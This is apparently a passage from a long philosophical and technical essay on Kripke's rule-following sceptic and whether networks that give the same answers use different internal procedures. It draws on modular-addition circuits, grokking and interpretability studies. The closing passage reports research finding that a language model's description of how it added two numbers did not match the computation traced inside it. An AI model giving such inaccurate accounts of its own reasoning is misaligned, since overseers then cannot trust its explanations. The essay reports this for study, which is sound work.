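Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* raises a doubt that a complete account of causes might not remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives a detailed account of the argument and the replies to it. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quaddition:

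x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If that is what you meant, the answer that fits your past usage is 5. Every sum you have done is consistent with both functions, just as every string of up to 20 letters is consistent with both Program 1 and Program 4.

The sceptic grants you perfect memory and access to every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, so her challenge does not rest on a lack of evidence. She asks which of these facts made it the case that you meant addition. If you cite a general instruction you learned, she can give its words a deviant meaning too.

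Kripke has three objections to the obvious answer, that you meant addition because you were disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 + 57. The first is that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers, and then it fits all your dispositions.

Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call the answer wrong, but if their dispositions determine what they mean, they mean a strange function for which 28 is right. His last objection is that dispositions describe only what you will answer, not what you *should* answer if you mean addition. Several philosophers deny that meaning involves any such "should", but even if they are right, the problems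 of size and error remain.

Kripke also considered the suggestion that you are, or contain, a machine that adds. If "machine" refers to an abstract program, the sceptic can ask what fixes the program's interpretation. If it refers to a physical machine, the machine can handle only finitely many numbers, and its gears may slip or its wires may melt. Whether this counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended, because another designer might have wanted a machine that did exactly that. The machine's construction therefore does not settle which function it is supposed to compute.

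Program 4 is a small example of this. The same length check is a fault if the programmer wanted the even-a rule and correct if they wanted the truncated version.

### Replies to the sceptic

Simon Blackburn answered the problem of size by comparing people to glass. A fragile glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact. Similarly, you might be disposed to add enormous numbers, even though you will never get the chance. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its physical nature, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that does not mean you have the potential to be world champion.

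Boghossian's objection seems weaker against a computer program, since we can add memory to the machine that runs Program 2 without changing the program's instructions. But this reply assumes that we can already distinguish the instructions from the limits of the machine, which the sceptic would dispute.

To address the problem of error, Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that you mean addition if you are stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations, where drink, exhaustion and the like don't interfere with your thinking. "Stably" means that the ratio of other answers to correct sums tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. The encyclopedia entry objects that you might mean a function like quaddition and be making a stable mistake whenever you give the sum. To exclude every such function, the definition of a normal situation would apparently have to include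 the condition that you mean addition.

David Lewis looked for the answer outside the speaker, in the properties themselves. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that when a person's usage fits several meanings, they mean the most natural one. Addition is more natural than quaddition on this view because adding, unlike quadding, is going on in the same way when the numbers get big. If this works, it ranks candidate meanings in a way that, unlike program size, does not depend on a choice of programming language. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions. Another difficulty is that people normally know what they mean without working out which candidate is the most natural.

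Other philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, or at least one that we cannot describe without notions such as meaning and understanding. Kripke called the idea of a basic state desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. Colin McGinn and Boghossian reply that he never showed that such a state is impossible. John McDowell blames the puzzle on the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can determine which actions accord with it.

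Kripke, speaking for Wittgenstein, gave up the search for a fact about the individual that settles which rule he follows. On his account, a community may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with its own often enough, particularly on easy sums, and if his mistakes are not too bizarre. Critics reply that this condition is itself a rule, so the sceptic can ask what makes the community follow it rather than a deviant one.

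The argument also threatens Chomsky's linguistics, which explains a speaker's sentences by their grasp of rules that cover infinitely many cases. McNally and McNally (2012), in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, quote Chomsky as finding the argument the most interesting general critique of his programme. He gave it a chapter of a 1986 book, but they conclude that he has no decisive answer to Wittgenstein. *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* also finds his answer inadequate. Cain tries to defend Chomsky by appealing again to the causes of speech. He sets aside the sceptic's more radical claim that nobody means anything by their words, because it would be a problem for everyone, not only for linguists.

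### Two questions about procedure

A judge who asks which rule a learner follows may want to know which procedure causes the learner's outputs, or which procedure somebody intended the learner to use. The intended procedure is a standard that the learner can fail to meet. Suppose a boy at the school that teaches Jespersen's grammar learns the Latin-style grammar from a friend and uses that instead. He makes no mistakes in English, but he doesn't use the grammar his teachers intended.

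Chomsky, Evans and Davies hold that inspection could in principle reveal which procedure runs. Davies sets the most definite requirement, which is that the inspector find causes that mirror the derivations and respond to the information they carry. In practice, that means changing something inside the speaker, or waiting for a natural change, and observing what else changes. Wright could agree if the inspector had a program to look for and an account of what it is to embody one. Quine holds that an inspector has nothing definite to find until someone specifies which observable differences count.

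Kripke's sceptic can accept everything an inspector reports about gears or neurons and still object to the inspector's claim about which function they compute. Suppose Program 2 runs on a real computer whose memory fills up after an enormous number of a's, and the program then gives a wrong answer. An inspector could describe this as a counting procedure that broke down, or as a procedure with a cut-off that worked perfectly. Both descriptions fit the machine, so even the causal question has a definite answer only for inputs the machine can handle.

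On all of these views, the intended procedure is a fact about the learner only if the learner set the standard, as Kripke's adder did. When the standard comes from a teacher, a judge who knows everything about the learner still has to find out what the teacher wanted. Dispositionalists such as Warren would look to the teacher's stable dispositions, which inspection could in principle reveal. Lewis would also rank the candidate procedures by naturalness. Philosophers who treat meaning as basic would not expect to find the intended procedure in any description of the teacher's brain that left meaning out. In later work, Wright argued that a person's own best judgement about what they intend determines what they intend, so the natural method would be to ask the teacher.

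A teacher may have had no procedure in mind. A teacher who only wants the even-a rule has reason to accept Program 1, 2 or 3. The choice between them matters only if the teacher also cares about something else, such as what happens when the letter c appears. If the teacher has never thought about c, the judge can ask the teacher to decide. George Wilson, who reads Kripke's argument as leaving room for facts about meaning, holds that what we mean by an expression is settled only over time. On that view, the teacher's decision about c would help create the standard, and there was no earlier fact for the judge to discover.

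## Do trained networks that behave alike differ inside, and does it matter?

A teacher who only wants correct answers can ignore how a network produces them, unless trained networks that behave alike learn different procedures and the difference later changes what they do. Researchers have studied both questions in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. They trained each network on 80% of the possible questions and kept only the networks that also answered the other 20% correctly. There are only 3,481 questions in total, so a judge can check them all, leaving no untested inputs.

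They compared two designs. Model B had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much information passes from one input position to another. In Model A, they fixed attention at the same value for every input, so the network could only add its representations of the two numbers.

Both models learned to place the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. A network usually has several circles, each with its own k.

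Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that networks like Model B add the angles of the two points, a procedure now known as the Clock. It requires multiplication:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network then gives each possible answer c a score, and its answer is the c with the highest score:

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

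Zhong and colleagues found that Model A averages the two points instead, which takes no multiplication. They named this procedure the Pizza, because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the rim. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle the Clock would find. To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from its units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The result is approximately

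Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds these to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza finds the midpoint, which lies at 15°, and doubles the angle to get 30° as well. The midpoint of 12 and 1 also lies at 15°, but it is 0.97 of the way to the rim, compared with 0.26 for 10 and 3. The Pizza therefore gives the same answer to both sums, with a much higher score for 12 + 1. It fails on numbers exactly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4 or 11 and 5, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle, even when their sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

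Because of its extra factor, the Pizza score for the correct c depends on a − b, while the Clock score does not. To tell the procedures apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answers' scores varied among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of their overall variation. This "distance irrelevance" is near 0 if a − b accounts for the variation and near 1 if it accounts for none of it. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Gradient symmetricity, a separate measure, compares how a score responds to small changes in each number's representation. It was 99% for Model A, which treats the two numbers alike, and 33% for Model B.

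The researchers also mixed the two designs, using a fraction α of ordinary attention and 1 − α of constant attention. Networks with low α mostly learned the Pizza, and those with high α mostly learned the Clock. The change was fairly sharp and came at a higher α in wider networks. One very wide network learned the Pizza even with full attention.

Distance irrelevance uses only the network's scores. To distinguish the two models, a judge needs to see those scores rather than a single answer to each question, but doesn't need to look inside the models. Whether they differ in output or only in procedure depends on what counts as output, as with Johnson's two grammars.

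### One procedure or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

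Each circle in the network does a rougher version of the same job, giving high scores to the correct answer and its neighbours on that circle, and low scores to numbers on the far side. Neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another, so only the correct answer scores high on every circle, and it gets the highest total when the network adds up the scores. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that with four randomly chosen circles, the correct answer has at least an even chance of beating every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score.

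They tested the idea on transformers of both designs and on simpler networks with no attention. Most units in the first layer after attention closely fitted the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. In most settings they tried, replacing the units with the fitted waves did not make the network less accurate.

McCracken and colleagues concede that the details can differ greatly. They compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a way to explore a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. Simple waves in a and b were enough to describe the networks without attention, but in deeper transformers some later units respond to a + b directly. They also cannot explain why some one-layer networks use every possible circle, while adding a layer reduces the number to a handful. They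 say these networks may be learning something significantly different that nobody has noticed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the values entering the units after attention in one Pizza and one Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. If attention had added the angles, these values would form a circle, with one point for each sum. In both networks they filled a disc, as they would if attention had averaged instead.

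The explanation is that a unit in either network typically receives something close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with the same shift φ for both numbers. This equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

which depends on the two numbers only through their midpoint. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units in the two designs responded most strongly to very similar pairs of numbers. On a statistical measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the designs were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart.

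The designs still differ on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 in distance irrelevance on the same statistical scale, although their ranges overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few units in the ordinary-attention networks that do respond directly to a + b. Ordinary attention therefore seems to move a network some way from pure averaging, rather than replacing one textbook procedure with another. Whether the designs use one procedure or two depends on which differences matter. A judge can use the abstract description to tell whether a network has memorised its answers, but needs the more detailed one to predict which sums the network is most likely to get wrong.

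### Which internal values are free?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much the inside of a simpler kind of network can vary while its outputs stay the same. Their network has two layers and only multiplies and adds. It turns an input x into hidden values h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output the same but can change all the hidden values.

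The full range of freedom depends on three parts of the input:

- **Information the task needs.** The hidden values must preserve it, but can stretch, rotate or mix it in any way that the second layer can undo.
- **Information that varies in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.** The hidden values can carry it in almost any form, as long as the second layer can cancel it.
- **Directions in which the training inputs never vary.** The training data place no limit on the weights for these.

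In one example from Braun and colleagues, a network has to give each item's position in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly but produce hidden values that form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

Random errors in the weights remove most of this freedom. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product must be 4. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

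σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

The sum of squares is 8 if both weights are 2, but about 1,600 if they are 0.1 and 40. The second pair produces a larger output error because the large weight multiplies the error in the small one. Only the pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) minimise the output error. Noise in the input affects the output equally for every pair, because the network multiplies it by 4 whichever weights it uses.

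For larger networks, Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, the expected error is lowest when the following sum is as small as possible:

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Here X contains all the training inputs, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. Minimising this sum removes hidden activity that the task does not need and fixes the balance between the layers. The hidden values for the training data can then differ only by a rotation or reflection applied to all of them together. Individual units can still differ between networks, but the training data now determine how similar any two inputs are inside the network. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden values, and the elephant is no longer possible.

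This freedom also makes comparisons between networks unreliable. In simulations, Braun and colleagues tested how well the hidden values of one network could predict those of another. The accuracy of the predictions depended more on the kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function. A judge therefore cannot infer that two networks follow the same rule just because their hidden values look alike.

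### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The visitors had no fixed target, and one line of descent happened to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it to copy the skull by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network produces a skull that looks identical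 to the original.

The values of a hidden unit across all the pixels also make a picture, so the researchers could see how each network builds the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Its ancestors' images had become symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull. The hidden units of the trained copy show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the output.

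Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the rest remains recognisable. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks the symmetry. The published pictures are a selection, but the researchers say they tried to show both networks at their best, and they released the complete set. They found a similar contrast when they changed many weights at once in random directions, which makes it less likely that the copy has an equally orderly structure spread across several units. Two other Picbreeder pictures gave similar results.

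The researchers call the copy's organisation "fractured" because it builds the two sides separately, and "entangled" because a change intended for one feature affects others. They argue that such a network will be worse at learning related pictures, since further training also works by changing weights. The sweeps make this plausible by showing what happens to the skull when weights change, but they don't measure how quickly either network learns a new picture.

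The evidence that large language models have the same problem is more indirect. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it used separate procedures for the same sum, but unlike the skulls, the two cases differ in their outputs. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might have learned a single procedure for addition or just covered more cases separately.

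### When equal answers stop being equal

The internal difference can never affect an answer if nobody changes the network, its weights keep their exact values, and the inputs stay within the range where the answers agree. Under those conditions, it doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answers to be right.

Networks that differ inside can behave alike even when some conditions change. Braun and colleagues prove that their linear networks don't need an orderly interior to perform well on new data or resist input noise. Both depend only on the product of the weights, which can be the same in networks with many different interiors.

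They tested the same question on eight networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks are not linear, so the researchers altered them in four ways that preserve their answers on the training data. Without noise, none of the alterations measurably increased the error on test images. With noise, the results compared with the original networks were:

| Alteration | Noise in the images | Noise in the weights |
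|---|---|---|
| Scale up a unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights to match | No extra errors | More errors |
| Add units whose outgoing weights are zero | No extra errors | More errors |
| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | No extra errors | More errors, but partly offset by averaging |
| Change the weights for input directions that never vary in training | More errors | No extra errors |

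An added unit's arbitrary activity reaches the output only when noise makes its outgoing weights non-zero. Together with the theorem, these results make noise in the weights the best-supported case in which structure matters. But the researchers deliberately altered the networks, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such differences.

The last row concerns inputs outside the training range. The altered network agrees with the original on every training image, but the two compute different functions when noise changes parts of the image that never varied in training. The letter c exposed Program 3 in the same way. Naturally trained networks can also differ like this. In the permutation-tracking models, one mechanism tended to generalise better than the other.

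Internal differences can also matter when networks are damaged, though the evidence is weaker. Zhong and colleagues removed all but three circles from the representations of the numbers in Models A and B. Model B still answered every question correctly, while Model A's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle left, Model A scored 32.8%, and its accuracy dropped to zero for particular values of a − b. This is the kind of evidence Evans hoped for, since the pattern of loss reflects the procedure. But Zhong and colleagues compared only one network of each design. They also report that Model A's three main circles can reach 99.7% accuracy, which would make the difference between the models very small.

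The most recent evidence on further training comes from *Are UFOs Real?*, in which Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. In a typical run, the network solved the training half within 1,000 steps but got almost all the other problems wrong for tens of thousands of steps, then suddenly learned to solve them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". During the delay, a judge who tests the network only on the training problems cannot distinguish it from one that has learned to divide. But the regular internal patterns of the final solution form gradually, starting well before the network's answers to the other problems improve.

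Sheppard and colleagues tried to speed up this process with a second, smaller network that tries to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal values. Training penalised the main network for values that were hard to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. In the most successful version, the median time over eight runs to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems fell from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

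The result suggests that internal organisation affects what a network learns next, but it is not a direct test. A direct test would be to take two networks that give the same answers but differ inside, such as the two skull networks, and train both on something new. It is also unclear how much of the speed-up comes from regular patterns. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, still made the main network generalise two to three times sooner. In another version, a fixed second network kept seven of the eight runs from generalising within 150,000 steps.

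## Can timing, visible steps, further training or self-report reveal the rule from outside?

A judge could train both skull networks on a new picture without reading any of their internal values. The judge could also time a learner, read any steps it writes down, or ask it which rule it uses. Psychologists have long relied on such evidence because they cannot determine a person's procedure by examining the brain. In the 1970s they argued about how much this evidence can show.

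### Pictures or propositions?

In the debate over mental imagery, some psychologists held that a person who pictures a letter has something like a picture in mind, which we can think of as a grid of filled and empty squares. Others held that the mind stores abstract statements about the letter's lines and angles. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone cannot decide between them.

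His reason was that a representation predicts nothing until somebody specifies the processes that use it. In his notation, E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns the result into a response. Suppose a rival theory uses different representations, and f converts each of the first theory's representations into one of the rival's. The rival theory can then propose these processes, each of which reads from right to left:

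E* = f ∘ E

T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

A mind that worked this way would convert each representation back, do what the first theory describes, and convert the result again. It would respond to every stimulus just as a mind that followed the first theory would, and pass through matching stages in the same order.

The proof requires that the old representations be computable from the new ones, so the new ones must keep every distinction the old ones make. Program 2's count can replace Program 1's bit because the count determines the bit. The reverse fails in a task that depends on the exact number, because the bit is 0 after both two a's and four.

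Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright. In the picture theory, people rotate a grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compare it with a stored one. In Anderson's alternative, they store the letter as a list of line segments with their angles to an axis, and change the angles in equally small steps. He thought changing a number slowly was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

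The proof therefore covers response times too, provided that each step of the mimic takes as long as the step it copies. If the mimic has to convert back and forth, it must do so fast enough to add no delay. Anderson thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule out such fast conversion, and that a more direct process was usually available anyway, as it is for the letters. *Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, it disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories.

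Anderson thought that some theories could be refuted. A result that contradicts one model also contradicts all its mimics. He also allowed that parsimony might narrow the choice between models and that decisive physiological evidence could settle it, though he doubted that anyone would find such evidence soon.

### Time as a count of steps

Zenon Pylyshyn, who had criticised the picture theory, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. In *Rules and Representations*, a conference talk, Pylyshyn (1988) imagined two theories that predict the same response times. One calculates the times from an equation, and the other derives them from the number of operations the mind performs. He thought psychologists would clearly prefer the second. In his view, response times are evidence of how much computation the mind does, and a theory has to explain them in those terms.

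Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Strong equivalence requires the same basic operations, which he called the functional architecture.

The toy programs show that timing depends on a machine's basic operations. Suppose a machine changes one binary digit at a time. Program 1 makes one change at every a. If Program 2 keeps its count in binary, it makes 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 4 changes at the first eight a's, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) changes all four digits. A judge who timed each letter would notice the long pause at the eighth a. On a machine that can add 1 to any number in a single step, the pauses disappear, although Program 2 is still counting.

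A programmer could also give Program 1 the same pauses. It would then need a count to time them, but its verdict would still come from the bit. The judge could correctly infer from the pauses that the program keeps a count, but would be wrong to infer that the verdict depends on it. Pylyshyn acknowledged the related complication that one system can emulate another's architecture. Strong equivalence then holds for the emulated system and not for the one that runs it.

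Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, describes Saul Sternberg's 1966 timing experiment. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their response times rose in proportion to the length of the list, but did not depend on where in the list the digit had been. This suggests that people scan the whole list, even after finding a match. Buller uses the result to warn against assuming that the brain follows the most efficient procedure.

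The result does not prove that people check the digits one at a time. Comparing all of them at once also takes longer as the list grows if the comparisons share a fixed capacity. Anderson gave serial versus parallel processing as another example of a question that behavioural data cannot settle.

Buller argues that timing can be evidence for one procedure over another only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a kind of brain state. Otherwise the same step could be a different physical process each time, so it need not take a fixed amount of time. He concludes that researchers have to study the procedures and the brain together, a position close to Anderson's exception for physiology.

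Pylyshyn suggested another check, which is to change what a person believes and see whether the pattern changes. Red and yellow light look orange together whatever the viewer believes about colour. But Pylyshyn would have broken his own habit of accepting conference invitations and stayed at home if someone had persuaded him that the conference was cancelled. He called patterns that change with beliefs in this way "cognitively penetrable" and denied that they reveal basic capacities. For example, someone may take longer to imagine a larger rotation simply because they understand that to be the task.

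For many neural networks, timing is even less informative. A standard transformer performs the same number of operations on every input of a given length, so a judge cannot tell from the time it takes to produce one answer whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

### What a clock adds to Gold's informant

In learning theory, Gold proved that no algorithm can identify every computable function in the limit from inputs and outputs alone, even if the functions always give an answer. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* proves that this becomes possible if the learner also gets a rough bound on running time. Each example consists of an input x, the output f(x) and a number b(x). The observed system needs at most c·b(x) steps, where c is a constant the learner does not know. A robot could get such a bound by timing a terminal with its own clock.

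The learner searches through Turing machines, simple abstract computers that have a finite set of internal states and read and write symbols on a tape. The following description of the search leaves out an allowance for differences between kinds of computer.

1. List all Turing machines, starting with those that have the fewest states, and set a counter C to 1.
2. Run the first C machines on every input seen so far, and stop each run after C · b(x) steps.
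3. Discard any machine that has given a wrong answer or failed to finish.
4. Output the first machine that is left. If there is none, raise C by 1 and go back to step 2.

Without the bound, the learner cannot tell a slow machine from one that will never answer, which made some classes unlearnable under Ex. With the bound, the learner rejects any machine that takes too long. It may reject a correct machine while C is too low, but it reconsiders that machine after raising C. Some machine computes f within a fixed multiple of the bounds, so C stops rising once it is high enough for that machine to pass, if not before. Only finitely many candidates then remain. The learner eventually rejects each one that fails on some input and settles on a correct machine.

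The learner also doesn't need a clock if it knows in advance how quickly the running time can grow with the size of the input. For example, it can identify any function computable in polynomial time. To cover arbitrary physical devices, the theorem assumes that a Turing machine can simulate any of them with a limited slowdown. The search is too slow to be practical because the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states.

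The learner recovers the function, but not the procedure that the observed system used. Programs 1, 2 and 3 can all run in time proportional to the length of the string. If the learner receives that length as its bound, all three programs provide exactly the same data, so it settles on the same machine whichever one it observes.

The machine the learner ends with depends on how it searches. The paper states that this is the correct machine with the fewest states, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. A larger, faster machine may pass at a low value of C, and nothing then makes the learner raise C to the value a smaller, slower machine would need. The theorem still holds, because either machine computes f.

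### Watching the work

A student who watches a teacher solve an equation on a blackboard sees the steps as well as the answer and the time it took. The paper models this by letting the learner see every symbol a Turing machine reads and writes and every movement along the tape, but not the machine's internal state.

This turns the problem into learning a finite-state machine. The hidden part of a Turing machine takes the symbol under its head as input and outputs the symbol to write and the direction to move. The learner can therefore list finite-state machines and keep the first that fits all the steps seen so far.

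Visible steps distinguish some procedures that answers and rough time bounds do not. Suppose we build Programs 1 and 3 as Turing machines that read the string from left to right without changing the letters and write a verdict at the end. Program 1 needs one bit of memory and Program 3 needs two, which fit in their internal states, so their visible steps are identical. Program 2 has to write its count on the tape, because the count can outgrow any fixed number of states. The judge can tell that Program 2 is different but cannot distinguish Program 1 from Program 3. In general, infinitely many machines share the same visible steps.

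The paper warns that inferences from external behaviour to internal computation work only if the learner already knows the system's architecture. Its results on visible steps therefore apply only to Turing machines. Pylyshyn makes the same point about timing when he requires a shared functional architecture. The paper adds that people make better guesses about the inner lives of animals more closely related to them, presumably because they already know more about how those animals work.

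Visible steps don't close the input gap either. Take any program P and input w, and build two machines that each respond to a string of n letters by running P on w for n steps. If P has not finished by then, both machines stop in the same way. If it has, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. The machines look identical until a string is long enough for P to finish. A general method for calculating, from the machines' descriptions, how much data a learner needs to tell them apart would therefore let us decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this, so no such calculation exists.

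### Further training as a test

A judge can also give a learner a few examples of a new task and see how it extends them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed such a test to find out whether a network trained to predict sequences had picked up the hidden state behind its data, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game.

In the simplest version, they give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small set D of labelled inputs. They then look at its predictions for other inputs and repeat the process with new labels. If φ(x) is the true state for input x, and m_D(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction, the two scores are

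respecting state: P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state: P(m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A network that gave every input the same label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. For the even-a rule, a network that tracked only whether the number of a's was odd or even should extend a label from ab to abb, which also contains one a, but not to aab, which contains two. A network that worked like Program 3 might instead extend the label according to the length of the string. The test could therefore distinguish networks that give the same ordinary answers.

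Vafa and colleagues point out that the test's scores depend only on which inputs share a state, not on how the network represents that state. They count this as an advantage, because earlier methods gave different results depending on whether researchers described an Othello board by colour or by whose turn it was. But it also means that the test cannot distinguish two procedures that sort inputs into the same groups, which is the kind of pair Anderson's conversion f produces.

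Transformers trained on Othello games chose a legal move about 90% of the time, but the test showed little sign that they had learned to group games by the board. They scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while the same design without any training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Further tests suggested that trained networks treat different boards as alike if they allow the same moves, which is all they need to predict a legal move. Across several network designs, those with better scores also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as working out which player had more pieces.

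Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for a formula to summarise them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

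The comparison was slightly unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a network given only positions had little information about the masses. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have computed from the positions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. After training, a linear formula recovered the coordinates from the network's internal codes for these symbols with an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, the network could not reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

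Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits with ordinary numerical coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The procedure then seemed to depend on how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | Recovery of ellipse measurements from internal values (R²) | Recovery of forces (R²) |
|---|---|---|
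| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They conclude that the first network fits an ellipse to the path, as Johannes Kepler did, and the second calculates forces, as Newton did. Both procedures give the same next position on an exact orbit around a sun of known mass. The first network, which saw more of the path, made more accurate long-range predictions, so a judge who went by accuracy would have preferred the network that did not calculate forces.

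Liu and colleagues had to read internal values to tell the two apart, and a value that an outsider can recover is not necessarily one the network uses. Fine-tuning, conversely, may fail to reveal something the network does compute, because the result also depends on what a short period of training can make use of. Poor force predictions after fine-tuning are therefore good evidence that the network will not readily extend Newton's law to new tasks, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits.

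### Asking the learner

In Gold's game, the hypothesis being judged is the program the learner states, so the learner cannot misdescribe it. But a language model's answer to a sum and its explanation of that answer are separate outputs, and different processes may produce them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

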